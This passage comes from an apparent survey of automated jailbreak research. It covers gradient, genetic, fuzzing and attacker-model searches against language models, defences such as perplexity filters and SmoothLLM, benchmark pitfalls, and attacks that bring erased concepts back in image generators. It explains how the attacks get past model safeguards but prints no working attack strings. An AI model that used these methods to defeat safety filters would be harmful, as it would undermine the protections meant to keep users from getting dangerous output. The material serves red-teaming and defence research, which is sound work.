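The program can add up losses across models in the same way. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on versions of Vicuna and of Guanaco, another open chat model, and then tried them on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. Researchers say a string transfers when it works on a model that wasn't used in the search. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each model attempted in 2023.

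| Model | Request alone | With one added string | With any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Google's PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Part of the increase in the last column comes from having more tries, as with repeated runs of Crescendo. PaLM 2 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

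These results attracted attention because they seemed to show that anyone who could run a search on an open model could attack commercial ones. But Zou and colleagues cautioned that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on images were already known to transfer well from copies to originals. That would explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable model in the table and why the attacks rarely worked on Claude 2, which came from a different company. Running the search for too long also reduced transfer. In the run on four models, transfer improved during the first half and then declined as the string became too closely fitted to those models.

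Later studies found transfer much less dependable. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GCG strings did not transfer reliably, particularly between models tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were extremely vulnerable, which suggests that the kind of safety tuning matters as much as the attack. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success depended on the model, the request and the string. Strings found using Llama 3.2 worked better on the less strictly tuned Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama.

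Strings optimised on one model can fail even on a modified copy of it. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds a small set of trained weights to a model, and strings optimised on the original model never succeeded on the defended one. This shows that a string can depend on fine details of the weights, but an ordinary update might not have the same effect, because the developers trained the added weights to resist this kind of attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking research, still lists poor transfer to closed and strongly tuned models as a limitation of gradient methods.

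### Cost and the quality of the answers

GCG also requires a lot of computation. With the settings above, finding one string takes 500 × 512, or 256,000, test runs of the model, plus the gradient calculations. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that this was five to six orders of magnitude more than a typical attack on an image classifier. They argued that researchers should therefore judge a defence partly by how much computation it adds to an attack.

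An expensive search can still fail. In the 2024 study of transfer, two of the three strings that the researchers optimised on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on every training request after 24 hours. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) speeds up the search by predicting the gradient instead of running the model backward, and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks in the same time. A search that needs hundreds of thousands of runs is still far slower than copying a prompt from a website.

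A deeper problem is that GCG optimises only the opening of the reply, so the model may begin by agreeing and then refuse, change the subject or write something useless. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters by scoring the same attacks in two ways. On a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 93.3% of replies contained no stock phrase of refusal, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% harmful. On a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the scores were 68.7% and 39.9%. By GPT-4o's judgments, checking for refusal phrases overstated success by about half for Qwen2.5 and nearly three quarters for Llama 3.2.

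Tan and colleagues also tried to make the search less greedy by letting it occasionally accept a worse swap. This increased the number of replies without a refusal phrase, but the share that GPT-4o judged harmful hardly changed. Improving the search for the opening may not make the answers more harmful.

### Perplexity filters

The weakness that defenders noticed first was that the strings look strange. Nothing in the loss rewards fluent writing, as *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, so the search has no reason to prefer a sentence to a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. A person would spot most of these strings at once. A program can do the same by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

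log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(token | all earlier tokens)

If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, the same as for a random pick among four equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above some threshold.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short string. Suppose a request has 30 ordinary tokens with an average log perplexity of 3, followed by 10 strange ones with an average of 9. The average for all 40 is 4.5, so a filter with a threshold of 6 would let the prompt through. A windowed filter checks short stretches separately. With windows of ten tokens, the last window averages 9 and the filter rejects the prompt.

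Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold just high enough to pass every harmful request in a standard collection when no string was appended. The plain filter then let through at most 1% of the GCG prompts on any model, and the windowed filter let through none. When the researchers added low perplexity as a second goal of the attack, the search had difficulty meeting both goals, and the attack soon worked no better than asking directly. They contrasted this with images, where attackers have many more ways to adjust the input and can usually get past an added detector.

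The filter's mistakes on harmless prompts are harder to accept. On a set of normal instructions, the plain version wrongly flagged about 6% and the windowed version about 9%. With the windowed filter, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would flag nearly 90,000 of them. Jain and colleagues concluded that developers should not simply reject flagged prompts but could send them for further checks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reached a similar conclusion, because perplexity varied so much between prompts that any single threshold would either miss many attacks or flag many harmless prompts.

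A perplexity filter detects odd writing rather than harm, and most handwritten jailbreaks in circulation are in good English. Gradient methods can also produce readable text, and both *AutoDAN* (2023), which shares its name with a separate genetic method, and *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found perplexity filters unreliable against fluent strings. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, found that the filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and badly against readable ones.

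### Random changes and a majority vote

Another defence works because GCG strings break easily. The search tunes every token, and changing one character usually changes the tokens around it. Ordinary requests are much less sensitive, and most models will understand "pleaze write a limxrick about a cat". In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG string reduced its success rate to less than 1% on the Vicuna and Llama 2 models they tested.

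A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains such a string or where it is, so SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt. It makes several copies, alters random characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A judge then labels each reply as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM returns one of the replies with the majority label, so the user gets a refusal if most of the copies led to refusals.

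Suppose that each altered copy still carries the attack with a probability of 0.2, and that the defence uses five copies. The attack needs three or more of the five votes. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%, where a single altered copy would have let the attack through 20% of the time. With eleven copies it falls to about 1.2%.

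Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it can also work against the defender. If the attack had a 0.6 probability of surviving in each copy, it would win a vote of five about 68% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every string is equally fragile. If one string in five survived all changes and the other four survived none, the average survival rate would still be 0.2, but voting would not help, because the surviving string would win every vote and the attacker would still succeed 20% of the time.

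Robey and colleagues derived a mathematical guarantee from a stricter assumption, that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the string have changed. Under that assumption, one can calculate the defence's exact chance of success from the number of copies and the share of characters altered. But real strings sometimes still work after that many changes, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows for the attack to work in a small share of the altered copies, as in the example above. This makes the guarantee weaker but more believable, though it still depends on estimating that share correctly.

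SmoothLLM worked well against GCG, the attack it was designed to stop. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random replacement of characters, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised strings against a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM, but it did no better than ordinary GCG. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of jailbreaks that another language model had written in normal prose, which keeps most of its meaning when a few letters change.

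Every extra copy requires another run of the model, and the altered text makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges mistakenly counted this as a jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changing the wording while preserving the meaning, since a paraphrase can destroy a tuned string without filling the request with spelling mistakes.

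### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Tan and colleagues also ran GCG on a larger model, OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on only 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful requests for computer code. They conclude that larger models resist the attack better, and suggest that their optimization landscape is harder to search. The evidence for a trend with size is thin, since the three models came from three developers and differed in their safety training. GPT-OSS also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so forcing a particular opening may matter less. And the researchers tested only 20,000 candidate strings per run, less than a tenth of the number in the original GCG experiments. The result does show that GCG can sometimes work on a recent model of this size, even with so few candidates.

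In *SlotGCG* (2026), a perplexity filter, an older defense, still blocked every attack by GCG and three of its variants. SmoothLLM did worse there than in its designers' own tests. Plain GCG succeeded against it 22% or 24% of the time, depending on how SmoothLLM altered the prompt, and newer versions of the attack often did considerably better. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), plain GCG succeeded 13.0% of the time with no added protection and 2.0% with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier that judges text by its subject rather than by how strange it looks.

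Resistance to GCG is weak evidence that a defence is strong, however. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attribute this gap to the common practice of testing a defence on old attack strings or on an unmodified GCG with a small budget. They consider gradient methods in general slow, hard to tune, still unreliable on text and regularly less effective than skilled human attackers, and recommend searching over the text directly.

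How much the gradient contributes is unclear. *TROPT* (2026) compared 14 search methods on the same models and the same jailbreaking task, ranking them by how far they reduced the loss. One method filled its shortlist using random numbers in place of a gradient, and its average rank matched that of GCG. Its results must therefore come mostly from testing many candidates and keeping the best. This method doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the probability of the target opening to score each candidate, and an ordinary chat window doesn't provide that probability.

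## Searching for prompts by genetic algorithms and by other models, from late 2023

If GCG works largely because it tests many candidates and keeps the best, an attacker may be able to search without gradients. Between September and December 2023, several groups published methods for doing this. Some methods breed new prompts from old ones, and others have a second language model rewrite a prompt after reading the target's reply. All of them need a way to score prompts, and the scores available depend on what the attacker can see of the target.

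### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidates, in this case prompts, and gives each one a fitness score. Selection picks parents, favouring those with high scores. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation makes a small random change. The results form the next generation, and the program repeats the cycle until a prompt works or it reaches a set limit. Many versions also use elitism, which carries the best few candidates over unchanged so that the best score never falls.

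The chatbot in the earlier example declines requests for limericks. The program searches for two sentences to put before the request, and it scores each pair by the probability that the chatbot will agree. The scores here are invented.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| I teach poetry. Please be brief. | 0.30 |
| It is my cat's birthday. Please make it rhyme. | 0.20 |
| It is raining today. Please be formal. | 0.05 |
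| I like trains. Please hurry. | 0.02 |

One generation could go as follows.

1. The program copies the best prompt, the one about teaching poetry, into the next generation.
2. It picks two parents at random, with chances in proportion to their scores. The scores add up to 0.57, so the poetry prompt has a 53% chance of coming up first (0.30/0.57) and the one about trains less than 4%. Suppose it picks the poetry and birthday prompts.
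3. It swaps their second sentences. This produces "I teach poetry. Please make it rhyme" and "It is my cat's birthday. Please be brief".
4. It takes another copy of the birthday prompt and changes one word, "birthday", to "funeral".
5. It scores the three new prompts and gets 0.45, 0.12 and 0.25.

The best score has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, and the average from 0.14 to 0.28. One of the children did worse than both its parents, because crossover can break up a good combination as easily as create one. The program needed only the scores, without gradients or an explanation of why rhyme and poetry teachers work well together.

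### AutoDAN

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of search in *AutoDAN*, which is separate from the gradient method of the same name. Their program begins with a handwritten prompt of the DAN type and has a language model write variations on it, which become the first population. The fitness score *S* is the logarithm of the probability that the target will open its reply by agreeing, so it is simply GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The chance of selecting prompt *i* as a parent is

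e^(*S*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*S*ⱼ)

Because *S* is log *P*, e^*S* equals *P*, so this is the same rule as in the limerick example. A prompt with twice the probability of success is twice as likely to become a parent.

The search works on words first and then on sentences. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then averages that with the word's score from the previous round so that one lucky round doesn't determine the result. High-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The program then swaps whole sentences between prompts and has a language model reword some of the results as the mutation step. The prompts remain readable because each step replaces text with text of a similar kind.

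On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without a system prompt, AutoDAN avoided a refusal on 60.8% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 45.4% for GCG and 2.3% for the handwritten DAN prompt. When a GPT judge checked whether the replies answered the question, the rates were 65.6%, 43.1% and 3.5%, respectively. The DAN prompt was still a useful starting point. A simpler genetic search avoided a refusal on 27.3% of requests when it began with an ordinary instruction and 41.5% when it began with the DAN prompt. Using a language model for the mutations raised this to 56.2%, and adding the word-level step raised it to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues found that the search did poorly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt. Selection needs some candidates to be better than others, so it helps little if they all fail about equally.

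AutoDAN's prompts for Llama 2 had an average perplexity of 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's. A prompt made of ordinary sentences can pass a perplexity filter, whatever the request. The filter that Liu and colleagues tested reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to zero but left AutoDAN's unchanged.

Because AutoDAN needs the probability of the opening, an attacker who targets a commercial model has to develop the prompts on an open one and hope that they transfer. Prompts developed on Llama 2 avoided a refusal 65.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, against 16.5% for GCG's, and also did well on Vicuna (72.9%). Liu and colleagues suspect that readable prompts transfer better because the search fits them less closely to one model. But prompts developed on Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 6.4% of the time, which shows that readability is not enough if the second model has much stronger safety tuning than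 the first.

### Scoring prompts by the replies alone

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, ran a genetic search that needed only the target model's replies. It started from strings of random tokens and looked for a single string that would work on many requests. A separate model turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for a reply that began by agreeing. The fitness score was the similarity between the two lists. The search estimated each string's fitness on 50 randomly chosen requests, so the smallest run, with ten strings over 100 generations, took 50,000 queries, and the largest took 150,000.

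The best strings succeeded on about 95% of new requests to Vicuna and 98% of those to Llama 2. These figures probably overstate the method's success, because a reply counted if it began with the target phrase and contained no stock refusal, and the models had instructions to begin that way whenever they knew the answer. One of the published successes, a reply to a question about poisoning, reads like advice on garden pests. The strings were gibberish, and Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might catch them.

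Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) based *GPTFUZZER* on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs to see what breaks. They collected 77 handwritten jailbreak templates, each with a blank for the question. In each round, the program picks a template and has ChatGPT lengthen, shorten or rephrase it, merge it with another, or write a new one in the same style. It then inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. If a judge classifies the reply as harmful, the program adds the new template to the pool.

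The program has to choose between templates that have done well and templates it has hardly tried. It gives each one the score

average success + *c* × √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

where *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is how often the program has picked that template, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose that *N* is 100 and *c* is 0.5. A template with an average success of 0.4 after 19 uses scores 0.74, and one with an average of 0.2 after a single use scores 1.27, so the program tries the less successful one. GPTFuzzer arranges the templates in a family tree and applies this rule at each fork, with a penalty for long lines of descent so that it doesn't spend its whole budget on one family. On Llama 2, the best template found this way worked on 60% of questions, compared with 37% when the program picked templates at random.

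The judge was a small model that Yu and colleagues trained on thousands of replies they had labelled by hand. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 96% of the replies held back for testing. Searching for stock refusal phrases matched on 71% and missed about two thirds of the harmful replies, perhaps because many included warnings or disclaimers. Counting refusal phrases can therefore understate an attack's success as well as overstate it.

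The handwritten templates had failed on 46 of 100 questions to Llama 2. GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best templates, with an average of 22 queries per question. That average excludes the 7,700 queries Yu and colleagues had already used to identify those five, by trying all 77 templates on all 100 questions. When GPTFuzzer started from templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it succeeded on 21 of the 46 questions and needed an average of 359 queries.

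The method transferred well to commercial models. Five templates developed on three other models jailbroke Claude 2 on more than 90% of new questions and GPT-4 on more than 60%, where a question counted as a success if any of the five worked. But Yu and colleagues concede that the new templates tend to resemble the old ones, so the search rarely discovers a new type of attack. It also leaves the question unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it, and a company may block an account that sends so many queries.

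### Search led by another language model

A genetic algorithm gets only a score from a failed prompt, while a language model can also read the reply and work out what went wrong. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) uses this ability in a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker then revises the prompt based on the reply and the score.

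With the limerick chatbot, the attacker might begin by asking for the poem. The chatbot declines, and the judge scores the reply 1 out of 10. The attacker then says the poem is for a birthday card and gets a description of the cat in prose, which scores 4. This reply suggests that the chatbot accepts the reason but avoids verse, so the attacker's next attempt focuses on the form. Random mutation would probably have taken much longer to reveal this.

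A later account of PAIR in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the method finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on attacks such as GCG. Its prompts are in ordinary language. The automated version of Crescendo works similarly, but its attacker builds up a conversation over several turns.

PAIR can waste queries by continuing to refine a bad idea. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which follows several ideas at once. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main addition as an evaluator model that predicts which prompts are likely to succeed. For example, the attacker might write four variations on each of three prompts. If the evaluator rejects five of the twelve, the program sends only seven to the target, and the best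 of those become the starting points for the next round. This saves queries to the target but requires more work from the attacker's own models.

All these methods search for prompts that their judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Chu and colleagues point out that this can make comparisons unfair. A method may use its own judge to decide when to stop searching, and its developers may then use the same judge to compare it with methods that were not optimized against that judge.

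### Best-of-N

The simplest automated attack makes random changes to a request and resends it until one version works, without using failed attempts to guide later ones. Hughes and colleagues tested this method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They found no significant relationship between the changes that succeeded and the content of the request. When they showed models both successful and unsuccessful versions, the models couldn't identify what distinguished them. The method also works on spoken requests, with changes to the audio.

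Best-of-N is almost the reverse of SmoothLLM, because the attacker needs only one success instead of a majority. If each of five copies independently succeeds with probability 0.2, the attack rarely wins SmoothLLM's majority vote, but at least one copy succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact way to calculate such rates from stored results. If *k* out of *M* stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one success is

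1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in ten attempts, a selection of three contains a success with a probability of 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The formula describes a real attacker's chances only if the attempts truly differ. If neither the prompt nor the target's behaviour varies, a hundred attempts are the same attempt a hundred times.

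Researchers disagree about how fast the success rate grows with *N*. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the original work found that the rate seemed to follow a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in attempts has a predictable effect. Averaging over requests of different difficulty can produce this kind of slow growth. Suppose that half of a set of requests succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.001. The overall rate is then 33% after ten attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000, because the easy requests soon succeed and the hard ones keep the average down. *Escaping Alignment* reports that the real curve is not a clean power law, and that a later change in its shape, which other researchers had taken for a change of law, may only reflect the limited size of the datasets. Developers who test a model a hundred times and extrapolate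 to a thousand will misjudge the risk if they use the wrong curve.

### The methods compared

Each of these papers used its own requests, judge and budget. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the finished version of the comparison quoted above, tested 17 attacks on nine models with the same 160 questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply on three separate criteria, including whether it did more than restate the question. Its judgments matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 640 replies, compared with 76% for searching for stock phrases.

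The last column of the table below shows how often prompts written for Vicuna worked on the other eight models. Without any jailbreak, those models answered 40% of the questions. The costs come from the original papers and use different units, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What the attacker must see | Reported cost | Readable | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 256,000 test runs per string | No | 35% |
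| AutoDAN | Probability of the opening | About 12 minutes per request | Yes | 55% |
| Lapid and colleagues' search | Replies | 50,000 to 150,000 queries for one universal string | No | Not tested |
| GPTFuzzer | Replies | 22 to 359 queries per hard question | Yes | 41% |
| PAIR | Replies | About 20 queries | Yes | 40% |
| TAP | Replies | Depends on the number of branches | Yes | 54% |
| Best-of-N | Replies | As many queries as the attacker can afford | Mostly | Not tested |

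GCG's transferred strings did worse than using no jailbreak. AutoDAN and TAP transferred best among the methods in the table, but PAIR's prompts, which are just as readable, did no better than asking directly. Poor transfer matters less for PAIR than it would for AutoDAN, because an attacker can run PAIR on the commercial model itself.

Chu and colleagues sort the attacks into six categories by how they produce their prompts. Human-based attacks copy popular prompts from the internet. Obfuscation-based attacks use codes, rare languages or indirect wording. Heuristic-based attacks, such as AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, modify existing jailbreaks by mutation or random search. Feedback-based attacks, such as GCG, PAIR and TAP, use information from each attempt to guide the next change. Fine-tuning-based attacks train a model to write jailbreaks. Attacks in the last category keep the question as it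 is and change only the settings that control how the target model picks its words.

The distinction between heuristics and feedback is not very clear, since AutoDAN also uses scores to decide what to keep. Whether an attack starts from known jailbreaks mattered more. Chu and colleagues tested most of the attacks against eight defences, including a perplexity filter and Prompt Guard, a small classifier trained to recognise jailbreaks. The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks. GCG and AutoDAN ran only on the five smaller open models, because those attacks need access that only these models gave.

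| Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a handwritten role-play prompt | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack, which uses indirect wording | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| LAA, a template with a randomly searched ending | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
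| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |

LAA was the most successful attack on undefended models but failed completely against Prompt Guard. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built on old jailbreaks keep the style of those jailbreaks, which a classifier can learn. PAIR and TAP write each prompt from scratch, so their prompts have less in common. GCG also starts without a known jailbreak, but the gibberish it produces is also recognisable.

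These results are good evidence for using classifiers against recycled jailbreaks. However, the study measured only how many attacks got through, not how many harmless requests the eight defences would block between them. Prompt Guard's rate of 0% also does not mean that it would withstand an attack designed for it, since Nasr and colleagues broke many defences with such attacks.

The models answered 42% of the questions when asked directly, so the success rates without defences don't measure the effect of the attacks alone. The questions covered 16 of the 17 kinds of use that Chu and colleagues found restricted in five companies' policies (all except child endangerment), and the models readily answered the milder ones, such as those on political campaigning and undisclosed use of AI. The average attack raised the success rate on illegal activities from 3% to 42%, but lowered the rate on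 undisclosed use of AI from 94% to 67%. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of all the questions when asked directly and 26% under the average attack, probably because it had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 did after its update in November 2023.

Chu and colleagues also repeated the black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. When OpenAI switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 in February, every attack except PAIR became less successful, and the handwritten prompts mostly stopped working. The success rates of GPTFuzzer and TAP remained fairly stable over the whole period. Rerunning an automated search can adapt its prompts to an updated model without anyone having to rewrite them by hand.

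### Repeated attempts and rankings in 2026

Research on automated search has continued on newer models, using both old and new methods. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) returned to genetic search for added strings, using black-box access. Ring-A-Bell, an attack on image generators, also uses a genetic algorithm. Some of the most useful results of 2026 are about how to measure these attacks, and they weaken confidence in any single ranking.

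*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an attack that repeats the same request unchanged. The replies differ because models normally choose their words partly at random. The measured success rate was 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 50% using a model judge, and 42% using the researchers' informal reading. Changing the evaluation procedure could move the same family of attacks from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

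*JailbreakRadar* has a similar problem with its sixth category. The attack that changes only the target's settings came third with 68%, but it had 50 tries at each question and needed only one success. The judge saw just one reply per question from each of the other attacks, so some of this attack's advantage must come from the extra tries.

Even by the lowest figure in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, simply repeating a request worked for about two requests in five. The researchers suggest that safety tuning may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, so that enough sampling eventually produces one. They also allow that some of the extra successes may be incoherent replies that happened to meet the judge's criteria. Either way, a developer who asks each question only once has not tested what a user could get by asking repeatedly.

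## Bringing erased concepts back in image generators, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers also used gradients and genetic algorithms in recovery attacks on image generators that had undergone concept erasure. When asked for an aeroplane, a model with that concept erased produces some other picture, such as an empty sky, instead of refusing. The attacker looks for an input that makes it produce an aeroplane again. The input can be a sentence, but anyone with the weights can also choose the numbers that represent a word or the random noise from which the picture starts.

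### How a diffusion model draws, and how erasure changes it

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. In training, an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers called a latent, *z*₀. The program then mixes the latent with random noise ε:

*z*ₜ = √ᾱₜ × *z*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

As the step number *t* rises, ᾱₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0, so *z*ₜ goes from a clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives *z*ₜ and a caption and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise.

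To draw a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, typically in 50 steps. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which reach the network through cross-attention layers. At each step, the network usually predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

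Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, reverses that difference. It retrains the network so that its prediction for "aeroplane" matches

ε₀(empty) − η × [ε₀(aeroplane) − ε₀(empty)]

where ε₀ is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model and η sets the strength. Suppose a prediction were a single number, 2 for the empty prompt and 5 for "aeroplane". The word adds 3, so with η at 1 the new target is −1. The word now pushes the picture as far away from aeroplanes as it used to push towards them.

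Other methods choose a replacement explicitly. Ablating Concepts, for example, maps "Van Gogh" to "painting" (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*). ESD's loss, like that of Ablating Concepts, covers only prompts that name the concept. It does not directly constrain what the network does with a partly denoised image of an aeroplane when the prompt is different or empty.

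### Recovery with gradients

Prompting4Debugging (P4D), by Chin and colleagues, looks for a new prompt that has the effect the old word used to have. It needs the weights of both the original and the erased model. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, give its loss as

‖ε₀(*z*ₜ, *t*, old prompt) − ε′(*z*ₜ, *t*, new prompt)‖²

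where ε′ is the erased model's prediction. In the example above, the original model predicts 5 for "aeroplane" and the erased model predicts −1. P4D follows gradients to find other words for which the erased model predicts 5. It samples one step *t* at a time, which is cheaper than adding up the loss over the whole drawing process.

UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the original model with a picture of the concept. The program adds known noise to the picture and searches for the prompt that best helps the erased model to predict that noise:

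average of ‖ε − ε′(*z*ₜ, *t*, new prompt)‖²

Yin and colleagues explain that this works because a diffusion model can also act as a classifier. A caption that fits the picture makes the noise easier to predict. A prompt that helps the model remove the noise from an image of an aeroplane should therefore also help it generate one.

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks on 50 test pictures per object. P4D recovered parachutes in 50% of cases from an ESD model that had erased them, and UnlearnDiffAtk did so in 58%. The rates were 58% and 66% for churches, and 32% and 46% for tench, a freshwater fish.

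### Ring-A-Bell

Hsu and colleagues designed Ring-A-Bell for an attacker who can't see the target model at all. It needs only a general text encoder, such as the one that Stable Diffusion uses, and it prepares its prompts offline. It starts with *N* pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and averages the differences between their embeddings:

concept vector = (1/*N*) × Σ [*f*(prompt with concept) − *f*(prompt without)]

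Here *f* is the text encoder. The calculation resembles the one that Arditi and colleagues used to find a direction for refusal.

For aeroplanes, one pair might be "a jet above a field" and "a bird above a field". Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and two such pairs give differences of (2, 0) and (2, 1). The concept vector is their average, (2, 0.5). The program adds a multiple of this vector to the embedding of an ordinary prompt. With a multiplier of 2, a prompt at (1, 4) moves to (5, 5). A genetic algorithm then evolves strings of tokens until it finds one whose embedding is close to (5, 5). The string need not contain any word for an aeroplane, so it can get past an erasure method that targeted those words.

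Hsu and colleagues report that Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate against most removal methods by more than 30%, and that some of its prompts also got past the safeguards of commercial services. Later estimates of its strength differ. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday objects and animals and found that Ring-A-Bell raised the rate at which ESD models drew them from 26.5% to 66.7%. In the TINA+ comparison, it recovered parachutes from ESD in 2% of cases and churches in 14%. The two studies tested different concepts and measured success differently. M-ErasureBench used a detector that locates objects within the picture, while the TINA+ comparison used a classifier that labels the whole picture. Ring-A-Bell also gets no feedback from the target model, so it can't adapt to how that model was changed.

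### Concept Inversion and the problem of imported concepts

Pham and colleagues abandoned words altogether in Concept Inversion. They borrowed a technique called textual inversion, which people use to teach a generator a new word, such as a name for their own cat, from a few photographs. The model's weights stay fixed and the program learns only the embedding *e* of the new word:

*e*\* = the *e* that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε′(*z*ₜ, *t*, [*c*, *e*])‖²

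where [*c*, *e*] is an ordinary prompt with the new word inserted. This is the loss UnlearnDiffAtk uses, except that the search can choose any numbers instead of only those that belong to real tokens.

In M-ErasureBench, learned embeddings brought the erased concept back in 91.1% of pictures from ESD, compared with 26.5% for ordinary prompts. The figures were 90.4% and 18.5% for Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that edits the cross-attention weights with a formula. Concept Inversion did less well against ESD in the TINA+ comparison, with success rates of 40% for the tench and 8% for Van Gogh's style.

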